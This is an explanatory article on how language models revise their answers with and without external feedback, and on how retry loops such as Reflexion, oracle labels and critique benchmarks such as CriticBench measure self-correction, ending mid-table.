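# Self-reflection in language models with and without external feedback, and how benchmarks try to tell them apart

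## What reflection means and where the signal to revise comes from

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are computer programs that write text. Developers first train a model on a huge amount of text, so that it can continue almost any passage plausibly, and then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. The model writes its answer in pieces called tokens (a short word, or part of a longer one), and each new token depends on all the text so far, including what the model has already written. This process never deletes a token, so the model can correct a wrong number only by writing more text that overrides it.

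Self-reflection is the usual name for that correction and for the checking that leads up to it. Schneider's (2025) survey *Generative to Agentic AI* splits it into verification, which assesses an output, and refinement, which tries to improve it. A model can fail at verification by declaring a correct answer wrong, or at refinement by finding the faulty line and then replacing it with another mistake.

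Early chat models mostly answered immediately. Given 7 × 12, they wrote 84. Developers train reasoning models to write a long chain of reasoning before the final answer. Given the same problem, a reasoning model might first write that 7 × 2 is 14 and 7 × 10 is 70, and then add them. This text is called the reasoning trace, or chain of thought. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) illustrates the difference with a riddle whose answer is a coffee bean. A model without reasoning answers "sugar cube" and then explains, line by line, why a sugar cube fits. The reasoning model lists a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, compares them with the clues, and settles on the coffee bean. The first model's explanation only defends an answer it has already given, while the reasoning model can change course before its answer is final.

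### Four questions about one correction

Suppose a model has to multiply 17 by 24. It writes 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 58, adds the two, and gets 398. The second product should be 68 and the answer 408. Now consider four continuations:

- A calculator reports 408, and the model changes its answer.
- A grader says "wrong" and nothing else. The model reworks the sum and gets 408.
- A user says "check your answer". The model goes back over its steps and gets 408.
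- Nobody says anything. Straight after 398 the model writes "wait, 17 × 4 is 68", and gets 408.

A test that records only the final answer scores all four cases the same, although the model did very different amounts of the work in each. Four questions distinguish them.

The three signals differ in how much new information they give the model. The calculator supplies the whole answer, which the model only has to copy. The grader supplies a single bit, whether the answer is right or wrong, so the model still has to find any bad step. The value of that bit depends on the task, since "wrong" gives away the answer to a yes/no question but rules out only one number among thousands on a multiplication. "Check your answer" carries no information about whether 398 is correct, provided the user would have said the same after 408. If the user asks for a check only when the answer is wrong, the request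 reveals that it is wrong.

A model can correct a mistake without new information because the question and the working often contain enough to expose it. Since 24 is a multiple of 3, any whole number times 24 is too. The digits of 398 add up to 20, which is not a multiple of 3, so 398 is wrong. This check requires no calculator or second multiplication. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) uses a purer case, the Boolean satisfiability problem. Finding true/false values that satisfy a long logical formula is hard, but checking a proposed set of values is straightforward.

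A signal from outside the model can also be wrong. In *Correction and Corruption*, Reitich (2026) had one model solve 500 arithmetic problems alone, and then again with another model's worked solutions. After seeing solutions from Mistral, the weaker model on these problems, Llama 3.2 corrected 32 of its wrong answers but changed 114 right answers to wrong ones, so its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%. With the roles reversed, Mistral corrected 263 wrong answers and changed 10 right answers to wrong ones, so its accuracy rose from 34.6% to 85.2%.

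A person, a program that adds "review your answer" to every response, or the model itself can start the check. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Spontaneous Self-Correction*, object that most earlier methods need a special prompt after each response to trigger a correction, and an extra system to insert that prompt. A model that starts its own checks also has to choose when to make them. *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine* (2025) reports that its method, PASR, refines some answers while the model is writing them and leaves others unchanged.

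Reflection can be called unprompted only in the sense that nobody asks for it at the time of use, since training can instil the habit. Zhao and colleagues first trained their models on examples in which solutions alternate with verdicts on those solutions. They then rewarded both correct solutions and correct verdicts, using a program that compared answers with the known ones. This program graded the models during training but was not available when they solved new problems.

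The slip 17 × 4 = 58 is a natural error, meaning one the model made itself during ordinary generation. Natural errors are hard to study because they occur unpredictably, and a strong model makes few of them on easy questions. So experimenters often supply the errors themselves, either by showing the model somebody else's faulty solution or by inserting a mistake into its working (a planted error), which lets them know exactly where the fault is. This changes the task somewhat, because whatever led a model to write 58 may also lead it to approve 58 on a second reading, and it may not have the same tendency to approve someone else's mistake.

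A model can revise its answer in a later turn or within the same response. If it revises in a later turn, it has already committed to an answer, so an experimenter can score both versions and compare them. If it writes "wait" and carries on within the same response, the earlier answer never becomes final and there is no "before" score to subtract. Finding out whether the check helped then requires reading the trace or altering it. The system that Zhao and colleagues built falls between these cases because it writes a complete solution, a verdict, and if necessary another complete solution, all in one response.

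### Three kinds of reflection

Reflection can be divided into three kinds, based on whether the model receives outside information about its answer and whether someone tells it to check its work. In feedback-driven correction, the model revises its answer after receiving information from outside, such as a test result, a tool's output, a grade or someone else's critique. In prompted self-review, someone tells the model to check its own answer but gives it no new information about that answer. In spontaneous reflection, the model checks and revises its work within one response without being told to.

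| After the model writes 398 | New information | Who starts the check | When the revision comes | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calculator reports 408 | The full answer | Whoever ran the calculator | Later turn | Feedback-driven correction |
| A grader says "wrong" | One bit | The grader | Later turn | Feedback-driven correction |
| A user says "check your answer" | None | The user | Later turn | Prompted self-review |
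| Nobody speaks; the model writes "wait" | None | The model | Same response | Spontaneous reflection |

Some cases seem to fit more than one row. AI agents, which are models that developers have equipped with tools such as a web browser or a code interpreter, can call a calculator halfway through a task without anyone suggesting it. This is still feedback-driven correction, because the information comes from outside and the model may have found the error only because of the calculator's result. If the original question ends with "double-check your work", a check in the same response counts as prompted, even if the model's "wait" looks spontaneous.

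### Two meanings of "intrinsic"

Researchers often call reflection without outside help "intrinsic", but they use the word in two ways. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) use "intrinsic self-correction" to mean review without any external feedback. Their models review because they are prompted to, so this is prompted self-review in the terms above. In *LR2Bench*, a set of puzzles, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) use "intrinsic" for reflection that the model starts by itself. They ask whether models can "spontaneously engage in the whole reflection process", and they distinguish their work from studies that prompt a model to critique its answer.

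Both senses of "intrinsic self-correction" exclude feedback from a calculator or a grader, but they differ on whether a user may tell the model to "check your answer." In the first sense, that prompt is a standard way to test intrinsic self-correction, while in the second it invalidates the test. A finding that "intrinsic self-correction fails" may therefore cover only models that were told to check their answers, and leave open what happens inside a reasoning trace. The first sense is still in regular use, including by Stav and colleagues and by Zhang (2026) in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, a study of 29 models with publicly available weights.

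### Counting repaired and spoiled answers

Whenever there is a first answer and a revised answer to the same question, each question falls into one of four groups: right both times, wrong both times, wrong then right, or right then wrong. Only the last two move the score. Hence

change in accuracy = share of wrong-to-right changes − share of right-to-wrong changes

where both shares are fractions of all the questions. Reitich calls this "an exact accounting identity, not an empirical model". It holds for any model and any kind of feedback, as long as the same questions and the same marking rule apply before and after.

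A model might answer 70 of 100 questions correctly at first. If it then reviews every answer, corrects 6 of the 30 wrong ones and changes 9 of the 70 right ones to wrong ones, its accuracy falls from 70% to 67%.

An experimenter can instead use oracle labels, the known correct answers, to decide when to stop. The program around the model compares each first answer with its label and requests a review only if the answer is wrong. The model never reviews the 70 right answers, so it cannot spoil 9 of them. It still repairs 6 wrong ones, and the score is 76%. The model's ability to review is the same in both runs. The nine-point difference comes entirely from the labels, which identify the answers to leave alone, something the model does badly. Under this rule the score cannot fall below 70%, even if the model repairs nothing.

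As Reitich points out, accuracy before and after review also gives only the difference between the number of wrong answers repaired and the number of right answers spoiled. If a model falls from 70 right answers out of 100 to 67, it may have repaired none and spoiled 3, or repaired all 30 wrong answers and spoiled 33 right ones. Published results include cases near both extremes. Zhang found that OLMo-3-7B had 533 right answers both before and after review on a set of 1,319 school mathematics problems, and no answer changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The model replied KEEP 869 times, and the procedure kept the old answer by default in another 432 cases. Stav and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy also barely changed on the multiple-choice part of BBEH, a hard reasoning benchmark, falling from 35.0% to 34.5%. However, review had repaired 12.75% of all answers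 and spoiled 13.25%.

To compare reviewers more fairly, researchers divide each flow by the answers that were available to it. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) made an early split of this sort, treating the chance of keeping a right answer and the chance of fixing a wrong one as separate quantities. Zhang's versions are the recovery rate (repaired answers as a share of those wrong at first) and the harm rate (spoiled answers as a share of those right at first). In the 100-question example the recovery rate is 6 out of 30, or 20%, and the harm rate is 9 out of 70, or about 13%. The identity then becomes

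change in accuracy = (share wrong at first × recovery rate) − (share right at first × harm rate)

and the starting score turns out to matter a lot. Keep the two rates and suppose that the model had only 40 right at first. Review now repairs 12 and spoils about 5, and accuracy rises to roughly 47%. With 90 right at first, it repairs 2, spoils between 11 and 12, and accuracy drops to about 80%. Identical reviewing behaviour looks like a useful skill in a weak model and like a liability in a strong one, simply because the strong one has more to lose. Reitich works out the break-even point: at a starting accuracy of 75% the recovery rate must be at least 3 times the harm rate, and at 95% it must be 19 times. So when a newer and better model gains less from review than an older one did, that alone is not evidence that it reviews worse.

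### Why the source of the signal matters

Outside a test, nobody has the oracle labels. As Huang and colleagues remark, someone who already had the correct answers would have little reason to ask a model for them, and other good external feedback is often unavailable too. Its availability depends on the task. A programmer can run code against its tests, and anyone with a calculator can check 17 × 24. But there is no such checker for a summary of a contract, or for advice on a decision whose results won't be known until next year, and a person who could mark either reliably would have to redo much of the work.

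Gains from outside feedback therefore do not necessarily show that a model can recognise its own mistakes, as Stav and colleagues warn, and a user without feedback needs a model that can. Someone who read the 76% in the example above and switched on automatic review would get 67%, three points less than with the model's first answers.

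## Retry loops with a failure signal, and what happens without it

In a retry loop, a model attempts a task, receives a signal that the attempt failed, and tries again with that signal in its prompt. Several widely cited claims about self-reflection rest on loops like this. These loops can raise scores a lot, but the score alone doesn't show how much of the gain came from the model and how much from the failure signal. Researchers have tried to separate the two by keeping the model fixed and changing only the signal.

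### How Reflexion works

Plain retrying wastes whatever the failed attempt revealed. Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Reflexion*, added a step in which a model writes a note about the failure before it tries again. One cycle goes like this:

1. The actor, a language model with a prompt for the task, makes an attempt. On a quiz question it writes some reasoning and an answer. In a simulated house it alternates short thoughts with actions such as "go to desk 1".
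2. The evaluator scores the attempt. The score is often just pass or fail, and the evaluator can be another model or a few lines of ordinary code.
3. If the attempt failed, a language model reads the attempt, the score and any earlier notes, and writes a new note about what went wrong and what to do differently.
4. The note goes into a memory that usually holds only the latest one to three notes, because the prompt has limited room.
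5. The task starts again from the beginning, with the notes in the actor's prompt. The loop ends when the evaluator passes an attempt or the trials run out.

The model's weights stay the same throughout, so all that carries over from one trial to the next is text.

In one published example, an agent has to examine a mug with a desk lamp. It searches the drawers, finds a mug and a lamp on desk 1, and picks up the mug. Then it goes to desk 2 and tries to use a lamp that isn't there. After the failure, the model writes that the lamp was on desk 1 and that it should go there first. It does so on the second trial and succeeds.

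### What reports the failure

The evaluator differs from task to task, and so does the meaning of the result.

| Task | What triggers another trial | Does it use the known answers? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, questions that combine facts from several Wikipedia articles | A program finds that the answer does not exactly match the stored one | Yes | GPT-4 with Wikipedia search: 39% → 51% of 100 questions |
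| ALFWorld, household tasks in a text simulation | The agent repeats an action with the same response more than three times, or takes more than 30 actions; in another version, a model judges the attempt | No | 130 of 134 tasks within 12 trials, using the repetition-or-length rule |
| HumanEval, writing short Python functions | The code fails tests that the model wrote itself | No | 91.0%, against 80.1% for GPT-4 in one attempt |

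Huang and colleagues list Reflexion among the methods that depend on oracle labels. This is true for HotpotQA but not for Reflexion's other two tasks.

On HotpotQA, Shinn and colleagues stress that the agent improves without access to the correct answer. The agent never sees that answer, but the program that chooses which questions to retry uses it. The program sends back only wrong answers, so a retry can never turn a right answer into a wrong one. The written reflections still seem to have helped. Agents that retried without them solved none of the questions they had first failed, even with some randomness in their output. In a version where the agent received the relevant Wikipedia text, adding written reflection gave a score 8 percentage points higher than only showing the agent its last attempt, a difference of eight questions out of 100.

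ALFWorld provides better evidence that the notes help. The environment reports when a task is complete but not when an agent is stuck, so the repetition-or-length rule detects that without knowing the solution. Someone running a real agent could use the same rule. The comparison agent got the same resets without the notes, and it stopped improving between the sixth and seventh trials. Reflexion finished 22 percentage points ahead. But the mug and the lamp were in the same place on both trials, so a useful note could just record where things were, which is worth remembering but is different from spotting a flaw in one's own reasoning.

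Notes did not help everywhere, either. In WebShop, where an agent must find and buy products on a simulated shopping site, Shinn and colleagues stopped after four trials because the agent was neither improving nor writing useful reflections. StarChat-beta, a much weaker model than GPT-4, scored 26% on HumanEval with or without Reflexion.

On HumanEval, the feedback signal comes partly from the model and partly from outside it. The model writes up to six tests, each with an input and an expected output, and a computer runs the code on them. The code's actual output is new information, but the expected output is the model's own prediction. If the task says that a final "y" counts as a vowel and the model overlooks this in both its code and its tests, every test passes and the loop stops on a wrong program. Only 1.4% of the programs that passed the model's tests on HumanEval were wrong, compared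 with 16.3% on MBPP, another set of Python problems. Reflexion scored 77.1% on MBPP, below the 80.1% that GPT-4 got in a single attempt.

Shinn and colleagues also removed the tests and the notes separately, on 50 hard HumanEval problems translated into the programming language Rust:

| Version | Problems solved, out of 50 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, one attempt | 30 |
| Written reflection, no tests | 26 |
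| Tests, no written reflection | 30 |
| Both | 34 |

Reflection without tests made the results worse. Shinn and colleagues say this happened because the model could not determine whether its current program was right, so it kept editing and broke working code. The differences are only four problems each way, which is thin evidence, but they suggest that the tests and the notes helped only in combination. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), nevertheless credits the 91% to "verbal self-reflection alone". That is hard to reconcile with this experiment, in which self-reflection alone lost four problems.

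### Taking the labels away

Huang and colleagues reran this kind of loop with and without oracle labels. They used three prompts: one for the first answer, one for criticism ("Review your previous answer and find problems with your answer"), and one for an improved answer. The model went through the last two steps at most twice. In the labelled runs, a program stopped the loop as soon as the answer was correct. In the unlabelled runs, which are prompted self-review, the model decided for itself whether to keep its answer.

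| Model and benchmark | First answer | With labels | No labels, one round | No labels, two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K (school mathematics) | 75.9% | 84.3% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA (multiple choice) | 75.8% | 89.7% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0% | 29.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
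| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 49.0% | 43.0% |

Every score rose with labels, and none rose without them. Some of the differences amount to only a few questions, since GPT-4 answered just 200 from each of the first two benchmarks and 100 from HotpotQA. On GSM8K, it answered four more questions correctly with labels and eight fewer after one round without them.

The drop in GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonSenseQA is much too large to be noise. Huang and colleagues attribute it to wrong options that look somewhat relevant, combined with a prompt that pushes the model to choose a different answer. The prompt implies that there are problems to find. One GSM8K question asks how much a man spends on yogurt in 30 days if he eats two a day and they are sold at four for $5. GPT-3.5 correctly answered $75, but when told to find problems with its answer, it wrote that it had made a mistake in calculating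 his spending.

Gentler wording in the review prompt reduced the loss in accuracy but did not produce a gain. Huang and colleagues tried three other review prompts on GPT-4-Turbo, including one that told the model its answer could be either correct or incorrect. After one round, the model's GSM8K score fell from 91.5% to between 88.0% and 91.0%, depending on the prompt. Llama-2's score fell from 62.0% to between 43.5% and 58.0%. These models are all from 2023, so the results don't describe later ones.

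#### How far guessing would get

The labelled result for GPT-3.5 on CommonSenseQA looks less impressive next to a very simple alternative. Each question has five options, and GPT-3.5 got 24.2% of the questions wrong at first. Suppose that, instead of reviewing anything, a program guesses at random among the four remaining options. If the label shows that this guess is wrong too, the program guesses again among the three that are left. The first guess is right a quarter of the time. The second is right in 3/4 × 1/3 of the cases, which is another quarter. So two guesses repair half of the wrong answers:

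75.8% + (24.2% × 1/2) = 87.9%

GPT-3.5 reached 89.7%. Over 1,221 questions, it repaired about 170 answers, while the guesser would repair about 148 on average. That difference is probably not due to luck, but it is a small part of the total rise.

For GPT-4, the same calculation starts at 82.0% and gives 91.0%, but the labelled score was 85.5%. GPT-4 did much worse than random guessing, probably because it tended to keep its first answer. The label controlled whether another round took place, but the review prompt did not state outright that the answer was wrong.

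Guessing can't explain the gains with labels on GSM8K, where the answer is a number. But GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 ran with random sampling, so a fresh attempt at a failed problem would sometimes succeed without any review. One would want to know how often this happens before crediting the review for the gains.

#### Extra attempts and better instructions

A loop also uses more computation than a single answer, so a fair comparison has to give the alternative the same amount. Huang and colleagues did this for multi-agent debate, in which several copies of a model answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own. Three copies of GPT-3.5 debating for two rounds produced nine responses in total and scored 83.0% on GSM8K, compared with 76.7% for a single response. Self-consistency, which samples several answers and takes the most common one, scored 82.5% with three responses, 85.3% with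 six and 88.2% with nine. Debate did worse than voting with the same number of responses, so its advantage over a single answer doesn't show that the copies found each other's mistakes.

Prompts can also give self-correction a hidden advantage. In Self-Refine, a 2023 method in which a model criticises and rewrites its own output, one task was to write text using all of 20 to 30 given concepts. The initial prompt did not make it clear that every concept had to appear, but the feedback step checked for missing concepts, in effect adding that requirement. When Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment, coverage of the concepts rose from 53.0% to 61.1% over seven model calls. When they put the missing instruction into the first prompt, coverage reached 81.8% with one call. Applying self-correction to those drafts reduced it to 75.1%.

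### A checker in place of an answer key

Oracle labels are artificial help, but for some tasks a program can check an answer without being given a solution. Graph colouring, for example, means giving each point in a network a colour so that no two connected points match. Finding such a colouring can be hard, but checking one only requires looking at each connection. A user with a new graph can run the same check, so gains that depend on it carry over to real use.

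Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, compared GPT-4 as its own checker with exact checking programs. They used graph colouring, planning problems such as Blocksworld (finding a sequence of moves that stacks blocks in a given order), and the Game of 24, where a player combines four numbers to make 24. In each round GPT-4 saw all its earlier attempts and the criticism they had received. A survey by Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, puts two of the results side by side:

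| Task | GPT-4, one attempt | GPT-4 checks itself | A program checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 87% |

GPT-4 lost most of its correct colourings by rejecting them. The loop stopped only when the model approved an answer, so after rejecting a valid colouring, GPT-4 went on to replace it. On Blocksworld, self-checking did help, though much less than checking with the program. Whether self-checking helps or hurts therefore depends on how often the model recognises a correct answer in that task.

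The source of feedback also matters in programming. Cai and colleagues list a code-repair experiment on APPS, a programming benchmark, where the success rate was 33.3% with feedback from GPT-4 and 52.6% with feedback from people.

Stechly and colleagues tested whether the checking program helps because its criticism is good. They reduced the feedback, first to a bare statement that the answer was wrong and then to nothing. In the last version, GPT-4 received the original question repeatedly, with no record of its earlier attempts, until the program accepted an answer. This version kept most of the gain, and in some cases all of it.

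Retrying with a reliable checker can raise a model's success rate even if the model understands nothing about its failures. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a puzzle on each independent try, the chance that at least one of 15 tries succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁵, or about 79%. The checker picks out the correct attempt, so the success rate rises to 79%, though the tenth attempt may be no better than the first. Multiple-choice questions make this even easier, since a program that never repeats an option will eventually reach the right one. Stechly and colleagues avoided them for that reason.

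A Reflexion-style score therefore measures the model, the checker and the number of attempts together. If the same checker is available in use, the score reasonably predicts how well the system will do, and someone choosing a coding tool may not care which part is responsible. Showing that the written reflections helped requires a comparison run with the same checker and the same number of attempts but no reflections. ALFWorld and the small Rust experiment have such a run, but the well-known HumanEval result compares 91% with many attempts to 80% with one. Even a clear benefit from the reflections would not show that the model can notice its own mistakes, because in most of these loops something other than the model detects them.

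### Telling the model where the mistake is

Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, studied finding mistakes separately from fixing them. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions that Google's PaLM 2 had written for five simple reasoning tasks, and marked the first wrong step in each, if there was one. People did most of the marking and agreed with one another almost perfectly. GPT-4, the best of the five models tested, located the first mistake, or correctly reported that there was none, in only 52.9% of solutions.

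To test whether PaLM 2 could fix marked mistakes, Tyen and colleagues cut each solution just before the mistake and had the model write a different step, then continue to a new answer. As a control, they did the same from a randomly chosen step. The table gives the recovery rate (wrong answers corrected) and the harm rate (right answers made wrong) for both.

| Task | Recovery, true location | Recovery, random location | Harm, true location | Harm, random location |
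|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting words | 23.5% | 11.8% | 11.1% | 15.6% |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 43.9% | 20.4% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Logical deduction | 36.9% | 21.6% | 11.4% | 13.3% |
| Multistep arithmetic | 18.0% | 10.6% | 0.0% | 8.9% |
| Closing brackets | 18.1% | 5.2% | 6.8% | 15.9% |

Retrying from a random step repaired some answers, but knowing the location of the mistake roughly doubled the recovery rate in most tasks and more than tripled it for brackets. The rates at which retrying spoiled right answers are rough estimates, because most tasks included only 45 solutions with right answers, but they still matter in practice. Tyen and colleagues calculate that on shuffled objects the procedure would raise a starting accuracy of 50% to 68.6% but lower a starting accuracy of 99% to 92.8%.

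They also simulated imperfect error-finders and found that for most tasks the gains outweighed the losses once the finder was right about 60–70% of the time. No model they prompted was that accurate overall. They then trained a small model to find mistakes. It did better than a prompted PaLM 2, a much larger model, on four of the five tasks, including when the task was new to it, but it still fell short of the 60–70% threshold.

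It is debatable whether this procedure counts as "correcting". PaLM 2 received no explanation of the error and did not have to understand it, since it simply continued from a solution with the bad part removed. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) object in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* that "resampling from a correct prefix requires only the same abilities as initial generation". They ask instead whether a model can find the faulty step itself once it knows that the answer is wrong.

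Samanta and colleagues' method, Thought-ICS, makes the model write one short step per paragraph. If a verifier rejects the answer, the model reads its numbered steps, names the first faulty one, and writes a new continuation from just before it. It can do this up to ten times. They tested eight models on six benchmarks, with either an oracle or the model itself as the verifier. The first column of gains below comes from pooling their results over all six benchmarks. In the middle column, the model judged its answer by writing questions about it and answering them without looking at the solution. In the last column, it also kept the text of its checks when it wrote the new continuation.

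| Model | Gain with an oracle | Gain with self-verification | Gain with self-verification, checks kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | +30.6 points | +1.5 | +1.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | +15.0 | +3.0 | +3.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | +18.1 | +2.2 | +1.9 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | +18.5 | +12.0 | +22.2 |

For the Llama and Qwen models, most of the gain disappeared when the oracle was removed, though the self-verified version still avoided the collapses that Huang and colleagues saw. With a simpler check, in which the model judged the solution while reading it, Thought-ICS fixed 10.8% of initially wrong answers and broke 3.9% of initially right ones. But the longer a correct answer stayed in the loop, the worse the models became at recognising that it was correct.

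Even the oracle column overstates how well models find their errors. Three of the six benchmarks, CommonSenseQA, GPQA (difficult science questions) and MathQA (arithmetic word problems), are multiple choice, and ten label-guided retries are more than enough to try every option. AIME, a mathematics competition with numerical answers, is a better test. GPT-OSS 120B rose from 32% to 59% there with the oracle, while a majority vote over ten samples got 43%. That comparison is still uneven, since voting uses no labels. A fairer one would use an oracle to pick out any correct answer from ten fresh solutions.

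Samanta and colleagues have more direct evidence that the location matters. They used three Claude models to judge where each solution first went wrong, and found that continuations from before the mistake were 2.7 times as likely to succeed as those that kept it. Some of this may be because errors are easier to find in easier problems, which are also easier to solve on another try. The experiment with Tyen and colleagues' random cuts does not have this weakness, because the experimenters chose the location.

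GPT-OSS is the odd case, scoring 83% on AIME with its own checks but 59% with a perfect oracle. Extra thinking is a likelier explanation than better judgement, because no judge is better than a perfect oracle. GPT-OSS is a reasoning model, but the experimenters made it write its first solution without its usual reasoning trace, and those solutions averaged only 527 tokens. Its checks averaged over 10,000 tokens per problem, and it could use them when it continued. It had no such text in the oracle runs. So some of what looks like self-correction may be reasoning that the setup prevented at the start.

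### When correct feedback does not help

A model may not use good feedback when it gets it. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving models about as much help as possible without revealing the answer. After each wrong attempt, GPT-4.1 mini received the correct answer, and the full worked solution where one existed, and wrote targeted advice. A filter masked the final answer if it appeared in the advice. The tested model then tried again, with all its earlier attempts and all the advice in its prompt, for up to ten rounds.

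Better feedback helped. Llama 4 Maverick solved 73.3% of the AIME 2024 problems with this advice, 26.7 points more than with feedback that only marked its answer wrong. But gains slowed sharply after the first two to four rounds, and every model ended below the score it would have reached if it had used all the good advice it received. On AIME, even the best models fell 15–25% short of that score. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, among the strongest models at the time, also fell short, with or without extended reasoning.

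The multiple-choice results are the strangest. GPQA has four options, so a model that never repeats a rejected answer must be right by its fourth attempt. Yet Maverick, told only "the answer is wrong", was still at about 86% after ten rounds. Jiang and colleagues found that models often kept choosing the same one or two options, no matter how many times these were rejected. The same pattern left GPT-4 behind a random guesser on CommonSenseQA, although in that case it received no explicit rejection.

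Jiang and colleagues then had another model, o4-mini, sort the problems that Claude 3.7 never solved by cause of failure. People who checked a sample agreed with it 96% of the time. Bad feedback explained some failures, but o4-mini classified between 62.8% and 100% of all failures, depending on the benchmark and the version of Claude, as "feedback resistance", meaning that the feedback was clear and accurate but the model failed to act on it. The high percentages can rest on very few cases, since AIME 2024 has only 30 problems.

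The cause is unclear. Models were no more likely to get stuck when they had been confident in their first answer, or when the question was about a well-known subject. Different models also got stuck on different questions, so a few impossible questions don't explain the problem. Making the output more random barely helped by itself. Generating 25 answers and discarding those already tried helped more, which is consistent with repetition being part of the problem, but scores still fell short.

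Some of these failures may also reflect a lack of skill rather than "resistance". In one task, models had to multiply numbers using the rules of base 16, and none got above 20% after ten rounds of advice. A model can be given an accurate description of its mistake and still be unable to do the multiplication. Shinn and colleagues found something similar in their Rust experiment. When GPT-4 got test results but wrote no reflection, the tests caught real errors but its fixes did not address them. A failed retry loop therefore does not show that the model missed its mistake, since it may have identified the mistake correctly but been unable to fix it.

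## Benchmarks that hand the model an answer to criticise

Critique benchmarks measure how well a model notices mistakes, separately from how well it repairs them. An experimenter gives a model a set of answers, some right and some wrong, and asks which are wrong. The experimenter already knows which ones are wrong, so the model's verdicts are easy to mark. Scores are comparable across models because every model judges the same answers.

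### How CriticBench works

*CriticBench* (Lin, Gou and colleagues, 2024) draws questions from 15 existing datasets in five domains: mathematics, commonsense, symbolic reasoning (such as working out dates), coding, and algorithmic tasks (such as counting the objects in a list). It includes 3,825 of the responses that eight models from the LLaMA, Vicuna and GPT families gave to these questions.

A program labelled each response correct or incorrect by comparing its final answer with the known one. GPT-4 then also labelled the responses, and people settled the disagreements. In one question about how long two machines need to make ten yo-yos, the correct option was C, 36 minutes. A model calculated 120 minutes but still answered "C". The program labelled this response correct, GPT-4 labelled it incorrect, and the human reviewer agreed with GPT-4.

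Lin and colleagues tested 17 models, most of them on three tasks. In generation, the model answers the question. In critique, it reads the stored response and labels it correct or incorrect. In correction, it reads the response and its own critique, then writes a new answer.

With worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4 scored 86.0 on critique and 70.0% on correction, far ahead of the runners-up at 64.0 and 51.3%. Models that were better at answering questions were generally better at judging answers too. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are mainly of historical interest, but later benchmarks reused much of the design.

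### What the critique score rewards

The critique score is F1, a standard measure that combines two fractions:

precision = wrong responses that the model calls wrong ÷ all responses that it calls wrong

recall = wrong responses that the model calls wrong ÷ all wrong responses

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Lin and colleagues compare the models with random guessing, which earns 50.8. A tougher comparison is a judge that calls every response wrong without reading it. Of the pooled responses, 51.63% are wrong, so this judge has a precision of 0.5163. It never misses a wrong response, so its recall is 1. Writing p for the share of wrong responses,

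F1 = 2p ÷ (1 + p) = 1.0326 ÷ 1.5163 ≈ 0.681, or 68.1 on the benchmark's scale

This figure is calculated from the benchmark's published numbers and is not a reported result. The same method gives exactly 50.8 for random guessing, which suggests that Lin and colleagues computed their baseline the same way.

Only two models beat 68.1, the score a judge would get without reading anything. GPT-4 beat it with all three prompts, scoring between 78.8 and 86.0, and GPT-3.5 beat it with one, scoring 69.9. Auto-J and UltraCM, two smaller models trained specifically to write critiques, scored 65.3 and 61.1, well above random guessing.

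An F1 score below 68.1 doesn't prove that a model can't tell right answers from wrong ones. A judge that flagged a quarter of the wrong answers and none of the right ones would be useful, but its F1 would be only 40. The score depends heavily on how readily a model labels answers wrong. Vicuna-13b labelled 22.0% of responses wrong when it gave only a verdict, but 4.8% when it also had to write an analysis, and its F1 fell from 41.0 to 11.8.

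The share of wrong responses also differs between domains, which makes the domain scores hard to compare:

| Domain | Share of responses that are wrong | F1 for always saying "wrong" | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 66.5% | 79.9 | 62.0 | 92.6 |
| Coding | 62.9% | 77.2 | 73.1 | 91.4 |
| Commonsense | 44.0% | 61.1 | 50.2 | 71.6 |
| Symbolic | 34.5% | 51.3 | 64.5 | 90.8 |
| Algorithmic | 34.0% | 50.8 | 46.2 | 63.5 |

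Lin and colleagues conclude that models are worse at criticising answers to tasks that depend on small details, such as the algorithmic ones. GPT-4 scored 29 points lower on those than on mathematics, but so does a judge that always says "wrong", purely because fewer of the algorithmic responses are wrong. The conclusion may still be true, but these scores are weak evidence for it.

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by using balanced F1, the harmonic mean of a judge's accuracy on right items and its accuracy on wrong items. A judge that always gives the same verdict scores zero, because its accuracy on one of the two groups is zero.

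### Correcting an answer or solving the problem again

A model that reads 17 × 24 = 398 and writes 408 may have found the slip in the working. It may also have ignored the working and multiplied the numbers again. A correction score counts both as successes, so it needs a comparison with how well the model does from scratch. CriticBench allows this, because every model also answered the questions itself:

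| Model | Solves the question itself | Corrects after its own critique | Corrects only the wrong responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 74.3% | 70.0% | 74.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.7% | 51.2% | 61.2% |
| Mixtral-8×7b instruct | 60.0% | 51.3% | 56.4% |
| LLaMa-2-70b chat | 51.5% | 44.8% | 55.7% |

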